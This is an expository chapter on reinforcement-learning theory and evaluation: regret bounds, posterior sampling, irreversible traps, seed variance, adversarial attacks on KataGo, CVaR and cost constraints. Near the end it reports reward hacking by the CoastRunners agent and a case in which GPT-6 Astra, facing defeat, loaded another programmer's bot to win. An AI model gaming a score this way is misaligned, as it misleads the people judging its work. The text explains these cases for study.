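During the episode, the agent takes the action with the largest Q. In the simplest version, the bonus is 7HL/√N(s, a), where N counts the visits to the state-action pair and L is a logarithmic factor. A pair the agent has never visited gets the largest possible value, H. A refund agent that has never looked up an order therefore values that action at 2, the maximum for two steps, and soon tries it. Bonuses also count toward the values of earlier states, so the agent plans to reach states it knows little about.

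The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, every estimated value Vₖ is at least as high as the true optimal value V⋆. The shortfall in episode k then satisfies

V⋆ − V^πₖ ≤ Vₖ − V^πₖ

The left-hand side depends on the unknown best policy, while the right-hand side is only the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its own policy. This overestimate comes from the bonuses and estimation errors along the path the agent takes. If it is small, the policy is nearly optimal, and if it is large, the agent is visiting state-action pairs with large bonuses, which shrink with each visit.

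Summing the bonuses bounds the regret. A state-action pair with N visits contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the T = HK steps of K episodes are spread evenly among them, so it is at most 2√(SAT). Multiplying by H, the range of the values, gives a regret bound of order H√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors.

This version treats the value of the next state as if it could vary by H at every step. But the variances at the H steps add up to at most the variance of the total return, so they cannot all be that large. A second version of UCBVI bases the bonus on the estimated variance, which reduces the main term to √(HSAT), about 4.5 times smaller when H = 20.

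The full theorem also contains constants and lower-order terms, one of which is 2,500 H²S²AL². An agent at the refund desk can lose at most one unit per request. With the constants and lower-order terms included and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below one unit per request only after more than 500 million requests.

### Posterior sampling

Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933, explores without bonuses. In a bandit, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the payout rate of each arm. It draws one rate from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyzed the version for MDPs, known as PSRL. The agent starts with a prior, a distribution over possible MDPs. Before each episode, it updates this distribution with what it has seen, draws one MDP, computes the best policy for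 it and follows that policy until the episode ends.

The agent thus chooses each policy with the probability that the policy is the best one, given the evidence. If it believes with 30% probability that looking up orders is optimal, it looks them up in about 30% of episodes. Arumugam and Griffiths have used language models to carry out these steps.

Osband and colleagues proved that the expected regret is of order

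HS√(AT)

up to logarithmic factors, for any prior. Given the history, the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one, so their optimal values are equal on average. The agent's expected shortfall is therefore the difference between what its policy earns in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one, and more data brings the two closer together. In their simulations, PSRL did significantly better than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar bound.

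*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that plain PSRL achieves the best possible rate for every prior, which had been an open question for over a decade. The regret is of order √(SAH³K) plus a lower-order term, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even when the prior links different parts of the MDP, so that an observation in one state changes beliefs about another. The proof assumes that the agent samples from the exact posterior and plans perfectly in the sampled MDP.

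These bounds are averages over the prior, so PSRL can still learn slowly on some hard MDPs, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. If the prior gives the true MDP a probability p, the regret on that MDP is at most the average bound divided by p. The guarantee is a thousand times weaker when p = 0.001, and there is none when p = 0. Anyone who relies on this guarantee therefore needs a reason to trust the prior.

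### The best possible bound

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, revised in 2024, settled the worst case for episodic MDPs up to logarithmic factors. Their modified version of an algorithm called MVP has regret of order

min{ √(SAH³K), HK }

for every number of episodes K, with high probability. Here the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, which costs an extra factor of √H compared with the setting of Azar and colleagues. A matching lower bound shows that every algorithm loses this much on some MDP, up to a constant.

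The square root resembles a bandit result. With M arms and payouts between 0 and B, the worst-case regret after n rounds is of order B√(Mn). An episodic MDP has SAH combinations of state, action and step, each of which can affect the return by up to H. Substituting SAH for M, H for B and K for n gives H√(SAH·K) = √(SAH³K).

Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode, which falls to ε after about

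SAH³ / ε²

episodes. For S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, or 5% of the largest possible return, this is 1,000 × 10 × 8,000 = 8 × 10⁷ episodes. At one episode per second, an agent would need two and a half years.

Earlier algorithms had the same leading term, but it dominated their bounds only after an initial period, which researchers call the burn-in cost. UCBVI, for example, has an extra term of order S²AH³ in this setting, and √(SAH³K) exceeds it only once K exceeds S³AH³. Zhang and colleagues list these costs:

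| Algorithm | Burn-in cost in episodes | With S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | about 10⁵⁷ |
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Modified MVP (2023) | none | none |

When K is below SAH, here 200,000 episodes, the minimum in the bound is HK, the largest possible regret. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns from the start, even though it has no burn-in cost. The lower bound shows that every algorithm loses at least a constant fraction of HK over that period on some MDPs.

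The theorem also has a factor of log⁵(SAHK/δ) under the square root. With δ = 0.05, including this factor raises the number of episodes in the example from 8 × 10⁷ to about 3 × 10¹⁶, even with the constant still left out.

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithms from the leading term of the regret bound. Optimistic algorithms incur these logarithms because their bonuses must keep every estimate above the true value in all K episodes at once. In the new algorithm, the logarithm in the main part of the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall below the true values, and the proof bounds the regret this adds. ChatGPT helped to remove a log H and a log S factor. The expected regret is of order √(SAH³K) + H³S²A(log K)². In the example, the second term alone keeps the guaranteed average shortfall above 1 until about 8 × 10¹³ episodes.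 The figure of 8 × 10⁷ is therefore better read as a limit that no algorithm can greatly improve on than as a figure that a known algorithm is sure to achieve.

*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) removes the horizon from the leading term of the regret bound when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The leading term is of order √(SAK), the same as for a problem with one decision per episode. The burn-in term is of order S⁸A³, or 10²⁷ in the example, and it is an open question whether it can be eliminated.

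The algorithm with the best bound may not be the best one to use. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) compared the modified MVP with UCBVI on random MDPs with three states and three actions. MVP's regret only began to level off in runs of a million episodes, while UCBVI with variance-based bonuses did far better throughout. On a five-state version of RiverSwim, a standard exploration test in which the agent has to swim against a current, MVP's regret did not level off at all during the run. Tightening the constants in UCBVI's bonus cut its regret on RiverSwim roughly in half, an improvement that an order-of-magnitude bound would not show.

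### When the state is a text

For a language-model agent, even 100-token inputs from a vocabulary of 50,000 give 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible states. K is then always far below SAH, so the bound remains HK.

The lower bound applies to every algorithm, so a better one wouldn't help. A tabular MDP can assign unrelated rewards and transitions to two requests that differ only by a comma, so an agent may learn nothing about one from experience with the other. A useful guarantee has to assume some structure that relates the requests.

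In a linear MDP, the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. For a refund request, the features might include the age and price of the order. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is linear in these features for any guess put into it, so a weighted sum of the features can express every intermediate estimate exactly. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where replacing a result with the nearest expressible function could increase the error. The number of weights the agent has to learn depends on d, and regret bounds for linear MDPs contain d instead of S.

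In a related model, the linear-mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions, and the agent only has to learn the weights. Goo and Hong proved that PSRL has regret of order d√(H³K) in this model, up to logarithmic factors and again averaged over the prior. The number of states does not appear in the bound. With d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, the corresponding number of episodes is d²H³/ε² = 800,000.

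*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) points out that every MDP is a linear-mixture MDP with enough features, about S²A. The linear-mixture assumption therefore helps only when the number of features, d, is small. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers that could serve as features, but such lists often have thousands of entries. With d = 4,096, the same formula gives about 1.3 × 10¹¹ episodes. The assumption would also require customers and databases to respond linearly to these features, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

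An agent only needs the optimal value function Q⋆ to act well, so a weaker assumption would be that only Q⋆ is linear in the features. Gellért Weisz and colleagues proved that some MDPs with a linear Q⋆ need a number of samples that grows exponentially in d or H, whichever is smaller. If the number were 2ᵈ, d = 100 would require about 10³⁰ samples. A d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, so one can hide the good action among that many others, and an agent that tries a wrong one learns almost nothing about where the good one is. Foster and Rakhlin discuss this kind of result in their monograph.

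Even if a neural network can represent the optimal values perfectly, an agent is therefore not guaranteed to learn them from a reasonable amount of experience. A guarantee also requires the structure to be present in the environment's transitions and rewards, which a developer usually cannot check.

### Resets and the diameter

These theorems assume that each episode starts afresh. This assumption is easy to overlook, but it is the most important one for safety. An agent that ruins an episode loses at most H, and the damage does not carry over to the next episode.

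UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, learns in a single unbroken run without resets. Its theorem instead limits how hard it is to get from one state to another, by means of the diameter:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of [ min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ]

*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a regret of order DS√(AT log(T/δ)) for UCRL2 after T steps, and a lower bound of √(DSAT). The diameter D measures how long the agent takes to recover from the worst mistake if it recovers as fast as possible.

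Suppose the refund agent can also delete the shop's order records, so it has five states and four actions, and restoring the records takes 10,000 steps on average. D is then at least 10,000. Ignoring constants, UCRL2's bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 3 × 10¹¹ steps. If nobody can restore the records, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, as *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes for the general case. *REGAL* (2012) extends such bounds to MDPs that also have states the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, but it still doesn't allow traps.

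### A trap with two states

No algorithm can do without an assumption of this kind. Consider an agent with two states, "working" and "broken", and a single run of T steps. In the working state, a familiar action earns 0.5 and changes nothing. There is also an untested action, and the agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in:

- In world A, the untested action earns 1 each time and the agent keeps working.
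- In world B, it earns 0 and breaks the agent for good, and a broken agent earns 0 forever.

The best policy always takes the untested action in world A and never takes it in world B. Until the agent tries that action, everything it observes is the same in both worlds. The probability q that it tries the action within the first T/2 steps is therefore also the same in both.

In world A, the agent holds back for the first half with probability 1 − q and loses at least 0.5 × T/2 = T/4. In world B, it breaks during the first half with probability q and loses at least T/4 from then on. The expected regrets are therefore at least (1 − q)T/4 and qT/4, which add up to T/4. So in at least one world the expected regret is at least T/8, or 125,000 over a million steps. This holds for every learning algorithm and every T, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both worlds.

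Prior knowledge changes the best decision, but expected regret still grows in proportion to T. If an agent is 90% sure that it is in world A, trying the action maximizes its expected reward. The agent still breaks in the remaining 10% of cases, so its expected regret is about 0.05T, the lowest possible with this information.

Optimism is the worst approach when an untested action may be a trap. An optimistic algorithm gives that action the highest plausible value, so it tries the action almost at once and is certain to break in world B. In an episodic MDP, trying untested actions early in this way keeps regret small.

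*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves a milder impossibility result for agents that don't know whether a better state is reachable. In its example, the best policy earns 1 per step if an action has a tiny chance ε of reaching that state, and 1/2 per step if the chance is zero. Failed attempts can never rule out a smaller ε, so an efficient algorithm cannot have logarithmic regret when the better state is unreachable.

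Some theorems do cover MDPs with traps, because they define regret differently. He et al. study discounted problems without resets and prove regret of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, with no condition on the diameter. At each step, they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Once the refund agent has destroyed the records, even the best policy may earn nothing, in which case the agent incurs no further regret. He et al. acknowledge that an agent can get stuck in bad states early on, so their guarantee is "not sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned". To interpret "low regret" in a theorem about a system without resets, readers need to know which comparison it uses.

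Resets are easy in a simulator or a benchmark, where software can restore the database after every attempt. A live shop can restore its database from a backup, so deleting records is a recoverable mistake with a known loss. It can't take back a payment to a fraudster who has vanished or an email that has disclosed a customer's address. For such actions, the agent needs information from outside its own experience, such as a rule that forbids them or a person who must approve them, because the first trial may do the damage.

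## Measured returns in deep reinforcement learning

Much of reinforcement learning's fame comes from game-playing programs that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy or the value function. The theorems on convergence and regret apply to almost none of these programs. Their developers learn how well they work by running them and counting the results, as developers of language-model agents do.

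### AlphaGo's match record

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best Go players, four games to one. A game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each, so the game tree has roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes. No agent could try every action in every state even once, let alone infinitely often.

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how AlphaGo worked. A policy network gave the probability of each move. DeepMind trained it to imitate about 30 million human moves, then adjusted it with a policy gradient as it played over a million games against its own earlier versions. This raised its win rate against Pachi, an older Go program, from 11% to 85%. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched a limited number of moves ahead, using the policy trained only on human moves to suggest moves and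 the value network to score the resulting positions.

The theorem on softmax policy gradients doesn't apply to AlphaGo, because it assumes a table of scores and exact gradients, while AlphaGo used a neural network and estimated gradients from sampled games. AlphaGo's value network avoided the kind of divergence in Baird's counterexample because DeepMind trained it on the final results of games rather than its own estimates. But it learned the value of one policy playing against itself, which may differ from the value of the best play. DQN, DeepMind's algorithm for Atari games, is Q-learning with a neural network, so it has all three elements of the deadly triad.

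The evidence for AlphaGo's strength is therefore its record, not a theorem. Its four wins in five games against Lee Sedol are a small sample. If each game had the same independent chance of a win, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 28% to 99%. AlphaGo's great strength is clear from the many other games it played. The claim that reinforcement learning has guarantees and language models don't therefore compares small tabular algorithms with large neural networks, which include AlphaGo's as well as language models.

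### Variation between training runs

Deep reinforcement learning involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions. A number called the random seed determines these choices in a given run. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms.

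*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the risk of a wrong conclusion depends on the number of seeds. If one algorithm is better than another by one standard deviation between runs, a t-test at the 5% level with five seeds per algorithm detects the difference only about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 17 seeds per algorithm.

Few researchers have the computing time for many training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that three to ten runs are usual, and that five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper might have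 reported. The median score varied so much between sets that papers could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order, and only with 50 to 100 runs was the uncertainty small. For one algorithm, the median from five runs was also too high on average, by about a third of its claimed improvement over a rival.

Some papers also scored algorithms differently. The usual score is the average at the end of training, but the developers of the CURL algorithm had used the maximum during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older algorithm, in the same way, it did far better than CURL. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several published improvements were only 50–70% likely to do better on a randomly chosen game. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't show how the algorithm would do with another seed.

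*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly use few seeds. It also distinguishes two figures that people often confuse: the standard deviation, which measures how much runs differ, and the confidence interval, which measures how precisely their mean is known. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the usual formula gives an interval of ±0.18 with five runs and ±0.04 with 100. But a shop that trains and deploys one refund agent gets a single run, which will typically be about 0.2 away from the mean no matter how many runs the researchers averaged.

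### The interquartile mean

A benchmark also has to combine scores from different games. Researchers usually rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, but scores far above 1 are possible. On the Atari game James Bond, two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50. In a benchmark of 55 games, a score that high adds more than 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on all 55 games would.

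Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. In this invented example, two algorithms each play four games twice:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Game 2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Game 3 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| Game 4 | 0.6, 8.0 | 1.0, 1.2 |
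| Mean of all eight runs | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For A, the IQM leaves out 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 8.0, and averages 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A has the higher mean only because one of its runs reached 8.0.

To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap. For each game separately, it draws as many runs as there were, with replacement, and then recomputes the overall score. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results as an interval. In the example, a quarter of the draws for A's fourth game contain the score of 8.0 twice, and another quarter don't contain it at all. A's mean therefore ranges from 0.4 to 2.4 over all possible draws, but its IQM only ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. B's mean and IQM both stay between 0.8 and 1.0. The bootstrap can't reveal variation that the runs don't contain, and Agarwal and colleagues found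 the intervals too narrow with three runs per game but good with ten.

The IQM has become a common choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it on Atari games, on the grounds that the mean and its standard error assume symmetric data without extreme values. The IQM is sensible for comparing algorithms but poor for assessing safety, because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. If an algorithm failed disastrously in one run out of five, its IQM might be the same as if those runs had been only below average. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which keeps the failures visible.

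### 155 games with exact tables

Deep reinforcement learning succeeds on some problems and fails on others, and a useful theory would predict which. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tests whether existing theorems can make this prediction. Bounds on the number of trials often depend on quantities that nobody knows for a real game, such as the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore wrote a program that visits every reachable state of a game and records every transition and reward.

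The resulting dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. All are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. They have between 3 and 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps, and the largest have tens of millions of states. Laidlaw and colleagues used the complete tables to compute the exact best possible return in each game. They then gave two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms five million steps to reach it. PPO succeeded in 95 games and DQN in 117.

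They compared the number of steps PPO needed with several bounds. In the formulas below, S, A and T are the numbers of states, actions and steps. L is the number of episodes of random actions needed for a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. W is the number of future steps whose rewards an agent must consider.

| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation with PPO | Median factor between bound and result | Accuracy in predicting success |
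|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T · Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | TL | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Optimistic exploration | SAT | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Planning window | T²Aᵂ | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Effective horizon | T²Aᴴ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

PPO solved 61% of the games, so always predicting success would be right 61% of the time. Predictions from the worst-case bound are hardly more accurate. The bound for optimistic exploration comes closest to the actual numbers of steps, but it is a poor predictor of which games are hard, probably because PPO explores at random rather than using bonuses. The planning window ranks games fairly well but overestimates the number of steps by a factor of around 100,000.

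### The effective horizon

The last row of the table comes from a pattern that Laidlaw and colleagues noticed in BRIDGE. Take an agent that acts completely at random, and compute its Q-function, which gives the expected return after each action if all later actions are random. In about two thirds of the games, choosing the action with the highest of these values in each state is optimal. These are also the games where PPO tends to succeed:

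| Is it optimal to pick the best action by the random agent's values? | PPO finds the best policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the games with this property and 29% of the others. A random agent plays terribly, but its average result after each action can still be a good guide to which action to choose. In a race, for example, even random steering does better from a position near the finish.

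At the refund desk, acting greedily on the random agent's values is not optimal. With an unchecked request, paying is worth 0.6 and refusing 0.4. Looking up the order is worth only 1/3, because the random agent ignores the result and then picks the right one of the three actions a third of the time. An agent acting greedily on these values would therefore pay without checking. One application of the Bellman operator raises the value of looking up to 1, because it assumes the best action at the next step. Laidlaw and colleagues call an MDP k-QVI-solvable if acting greedily on the random agent's values is optimal after k − 1 such applications. The refund desk has k = 2, and nearly all the games in BRIDGE have a very small k.

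They turned the pattern into an algorithm called GORP. To choose an action, it tries every sequence of k actions from the current state, completes the episode at random m times after each sequence, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, moves on to the next state and repeats. There are T states to decide in, Aᵏ sequences, m episodes for each and T steps per episode, so the total number of steps is

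T · Aᵏ · m · T = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon H is the smallest value of the exponent k + log_A m for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. H is about as large as T when only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, so learning takes exponentially long, but it barely grows with T when every correct action earns a reward. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 1.8 × 10⁸ steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so even this bound is more than a hundred times too high.

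The effective horizon, H, can also account for a change in the reward or a better starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid games with extra rewards for progress. For PPO, the changes in the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with 0.70 compared with 0.35. In other tests, they started PPO from a policy trained on human play or on a similar game. H predicted the effect of this starting policy when they used it in place of the random agent in the definition of H. This fits the results for RL fine-tuning, which works best when the model already succeeds occasionally.

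Laidlaw and colleagues proved the bound for GORP and also proved bounds for two variants that are closer to PPO and DQN. For PPO and DQN themselves, the link is a correlation. Calculating H requires the complete table of the game, which a developer facing a new problem doesn't have. The effective horizon therefore helps explain past results but cannot certify a refund agent.

### Games with chance

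Deterministic games are a special case, because an agent can solve them by memorizing one sequence of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds "sticky actions" to the same 155 games, so that at each step the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the chosen one. In more than half of these games, acting on the random agent's values still achieves at least 95% of the best possible return.

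GORP fails here because it can't return to the same state to try another action. Its replacement, SQIRL, also collects random episodes but trains a neural network to predict their returns from the state and action. This lets it use experience from similar states. It then applies the Bellman operator up to four times, again with a trained network. PPO solved 96 of the games, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

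A theorem bounds the number of steps SQIRL needs. The bound is exponential in a version of the effective horizon but not in the full horizon, and it doesn't depend on the number of states. The theorem covers neural networks if they predict accurately on new data from the same distribution as their training data. Networks often do, and for a network of limited size this can be proved for the weights with the smallest squared error, though training isn't guaranteed to find those weights. The theorem is still one of the few results that explain why random exploration and neural networks work together, and developers can use held-out data to test the one assumption it leaves unproven, that the trained network predicts accurately on new data.

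### Beating KataGo

All these scores average over the situations in a benchmark, and an average can be a poor guide to the worst case. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human in normal games, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. This opponent loses to human amateurs, and human experts have learned to copy its method without a computer.

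Wang and colleagues trained the opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network for the likely reply to any move, but had no access to the weights. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The opponent learned a strategy called the "cyclic attack", in which it lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the opponent's stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it.

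An agent's opponent is part of its environment, so a different opponent amounts to a different MDP, with different transition probabilities. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a high return in that MDP does not guarantee a high return against other opponents. The theorems on regret avoid this problem by covering every MDP of a given size, but they require enormous numbers of trials.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the cyclic attack to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, to test whether the original type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers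 against each defence. In the table, "visits" measures how much a program searches before each move. KataGo's play in ordinary games is superhuman at 64 visits. The vision transformer needs far more search and reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | A new attack that isn't cyclic | 91% | 512 |
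| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| More examples (May 2024 version) | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The version of KataGo trained on examples never lost to the original attacker, and the separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes few resources, but that defending against the next one remains unsolved. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself gains little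 from exploring such positions.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how badly an agent can do. A failed search for attacks proves much less, because a better search might succeed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a faster way to search for situations that an agent handles badly. The method doesn't require training an opponent.

Two reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that the gap between average and worst case persists. In July, as 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game, but commentators still considered the result a surprise. He won that game with solid, conventional play. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now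 beat the top Go programs by "playing dumb", making such disorderly moves that the program follows along and slowly loses. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he added that this works even if the human gives the program a nine-stone head start. His remark does not come from a controlled test, but it agrees with the experiments.

### Averages of the worst cases

One alternative to the mean return is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated share of the worst outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that recommends it for safety-critical tasks, defines it for a loss L as

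CVaR_ρ(L) = E[ L | L ≥ q_ρ(L) ]

where q_ρ(L) is the loss that a share ρ of the cases do not exceed. With ρ = 0.95, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Suppose one refund agent loses $10 on every request through small errors. Another makes no errors on 99 requests out of 100 and loses $1,000 on the remaining one. Both lose $10 per request on average. In the worst 5% of cases, the first agent still loses $10 per request, while the second loses an average of $200, because it loses $1,000 on one request in five and nothing on the rest. A shop that can absorb small losses but not large ones should prefer the first agent, even though the two have the same mean loss.

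The formula is exact only when losses vary continuously, so it gives the wrong value for the agent with rare large losses. Since 99% of that agent's losses are zero, q₀.₉₅ is $0 and every request satisfies L ≥ 0. A program that applies the formula literally therefore averages over all requests and returns $10. When losses don't vary continuously, one has to sort them and average exactly the worst 5%.

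CVaR also takes more data to estimate than a mean, because it uses only a small share of the cases. In a test with 100 requests, there is a 37% chance that the $1,000 loss doesn't occur and the agent looks perfect. CVaR still depends on how often each kind of request arrives. If a fraudster discovers which request triggers the loss and sends it every day, the loss no longer occurs in only one of 100 requests. KataGo's average over its worst 5% of ordinary games wouldn't have revealed the cyclic attack if no ordinary opponent played it.

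### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP keeps a harm separate from the reward. Each step has a reward r and also a cost c, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[ r₁ + … + r_H ]  subject to  E[ c₁ + … + c_H ] ≤ d

where d is the largest acceptable expected cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose the shop's order system is down, so the refund agent can only pay or refuse. Paying earns 0.6 on average and refusing earns 0.4. Each payment to a customer who doesn't qualify has a cost of 1, and 40% of payments go to such customers. Let the limit on expected cost be d = 0.1. An agent that pays with probability p has an expected cost of 0.4p, so p can be at most 0.25. The best policy pays a quarter of the requests at random and earns 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45 on average.

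The best policy here has to randomize, although an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't. The example also shows why a fixed penalty in the reward can't fully replace a limit. If the agent maximizes r − λc, paying is worth 0.6 − 0.4λ. The agent pays everyone when λ is below 0.5 and nobody when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, so paying a quarter of people earns no more than paying any other fraction.

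The limit applies to an average, so an agent can satisfy it and still make a wrongful payment on one request in ten. One could limit the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean. To rule out an action altogether, such as deleting the order records, the software has to check each action before it takes effect.

### The reward that someone wrote down

The mean, the IQM, CVaR and the cost limit all use numbers that a developer has defined, so none of them helps if those numbers are wrong.

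In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

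Language models can exploit a score in a similar way. *GPT-6 Astra* (Frank, 2026) reports a case from StarSkirmish, a benchmark in which programs compete at the strategy game StarCraft. Facing defeat, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra loaded the code of Stardust, a bot written by someone else. If a contest counts only wins, using another programmer's code doesn't lower the score.

A small error in the reward does little harm if it is small at every step, in every state and for every action. If the written reward never differs from the intended one by more than e, the two returns of any policy over H steps differ by at most eH. The best policy for the written reward may look better than it is by up to eH, and the policy the developer wanted may look worse than it is by up to eH, so the agent loses at most 2eH of the intended return. At the refund desk, with H = 2 and e = 0.05, the loss is at most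 0.2 per request.

The condition has to hold everywhere, including in states that nobody thought of. In CoastRunners, points tracked progress well enough along the normal course but not in the lagoon. A weak learner might never have discovered the lagoon, whereas an algorithm with a convergence theorem would be certain to find the policy with the most points. If a shop rewarded its refund agent for customer ratings, and customers gave the best ratings whenever they received money, an algorithm with low regret would soon learn to refund almost everybody.

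## Theorems about language models as decision-makers

Some theorems about language models describe how fast the average score rises during RL fine-tuning and when it fails to rise. Others are about models with frozen weights that adapt through the text in their prompts.

### Groups of answers

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model answers prompt x with the text y. The policy gradient for this prompt is the average, over the model's answers, of

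A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The advantage A(y) is the score of y minus the model's average score on that prompt. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so log π(y|x) is a sum with one term per token, and every token gets the same advantage.

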